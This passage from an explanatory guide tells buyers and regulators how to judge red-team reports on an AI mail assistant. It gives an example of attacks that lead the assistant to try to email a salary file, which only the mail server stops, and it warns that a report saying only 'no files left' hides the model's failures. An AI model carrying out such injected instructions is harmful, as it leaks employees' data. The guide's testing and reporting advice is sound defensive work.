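| New permission | The assistant can send mail to approved suppliers without an employee's consent | Attempts to misuse the permission, starting with attacks that the approval rule used to stop |

The last row depends on good records. Suppose the approval rule is in place, and in a later test 10 attacks get the assistant to try to send the salary file, but the mail server holds every message. The report should record that all 10 attacks got past the model and that the server stopped them. If it records only "no files left the company", administrators who consider relaxing the rule won't know that the model still fails to stop these attacks.

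Someone also has to notice when the system changes. The company controls its own tools and permissions, but the provider controls the model, so the contract should require notice of a new version or let the company keep the old one until it has finished testing. Software Secured also recommends retesting after a serious incident and before certification audits. An annual test is still useful because new attacks may work on a system that hasn't changed.

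### Questions for a buyer or regulator

OWASP has published a free guide to choosing a testing firm, *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the guide's warning signs include stock jailbreak prompts presented as original work, claims of complete coverage, and scores that nobody can explain or reproduce. The guide also calls for people to verify severe findings. These criteria are also useful to someone who did not choose the testers and has only their report.

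A supplier may have good reasons to withhold the attacks themselves. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends giving sensitive details to an independent third party and publishing that party's statement, and a regulator could ask for the same arrangement. None of the questions below requires the supplier to reveal a working attack. A poor answer may only mean that the salesperson doesn't know, so the next step is to ask to speak to the person who ran the test.

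| Question | An answer that should reassure | An answer that should not |
|---|---|---|
| What did the testers attack, and what did they leave out? | "The whole assistant, with its mail, documents and permissions. We left out the provider's servers because we had no authority to test them." | "Everything on our certificate." |
| Which version did they test? | "This model version with these settings, in the first two weeks of November. Staff still use both." | "The latest version." |
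| Who attacked it, and for how long? | "Two named specialists from a firm that did not build or advise on the system. They had eight days." | "An industry-leading platform scanned it overnight." |
| Did they adapt their attacks? | "Yes. They rewrote each attack after it failed, and they first succeeded on attempt 37." | "They ran 5,000 standard prompts." |
| How many attempts did they make, and how many succeeded? | "18 of 120, in 5 of 12 scenarios. Each attempt was one uploaded document." | "We scored 98 out of 100." |
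| Who decided whether an attack had succeeded? | "A program checked the mail log, and two people reviewed every success and a sample of the failures." | "The tool decides that automatically." |
| What remains open? | "Two findings, with these owners and dates. Our operations director has accepted a third risk until March." | "Nothing. We are fully compliant." |
| What other tests did you commission this year? | "Three. Here are the dates, and one of them went badly." | "This is the only one that matters." |
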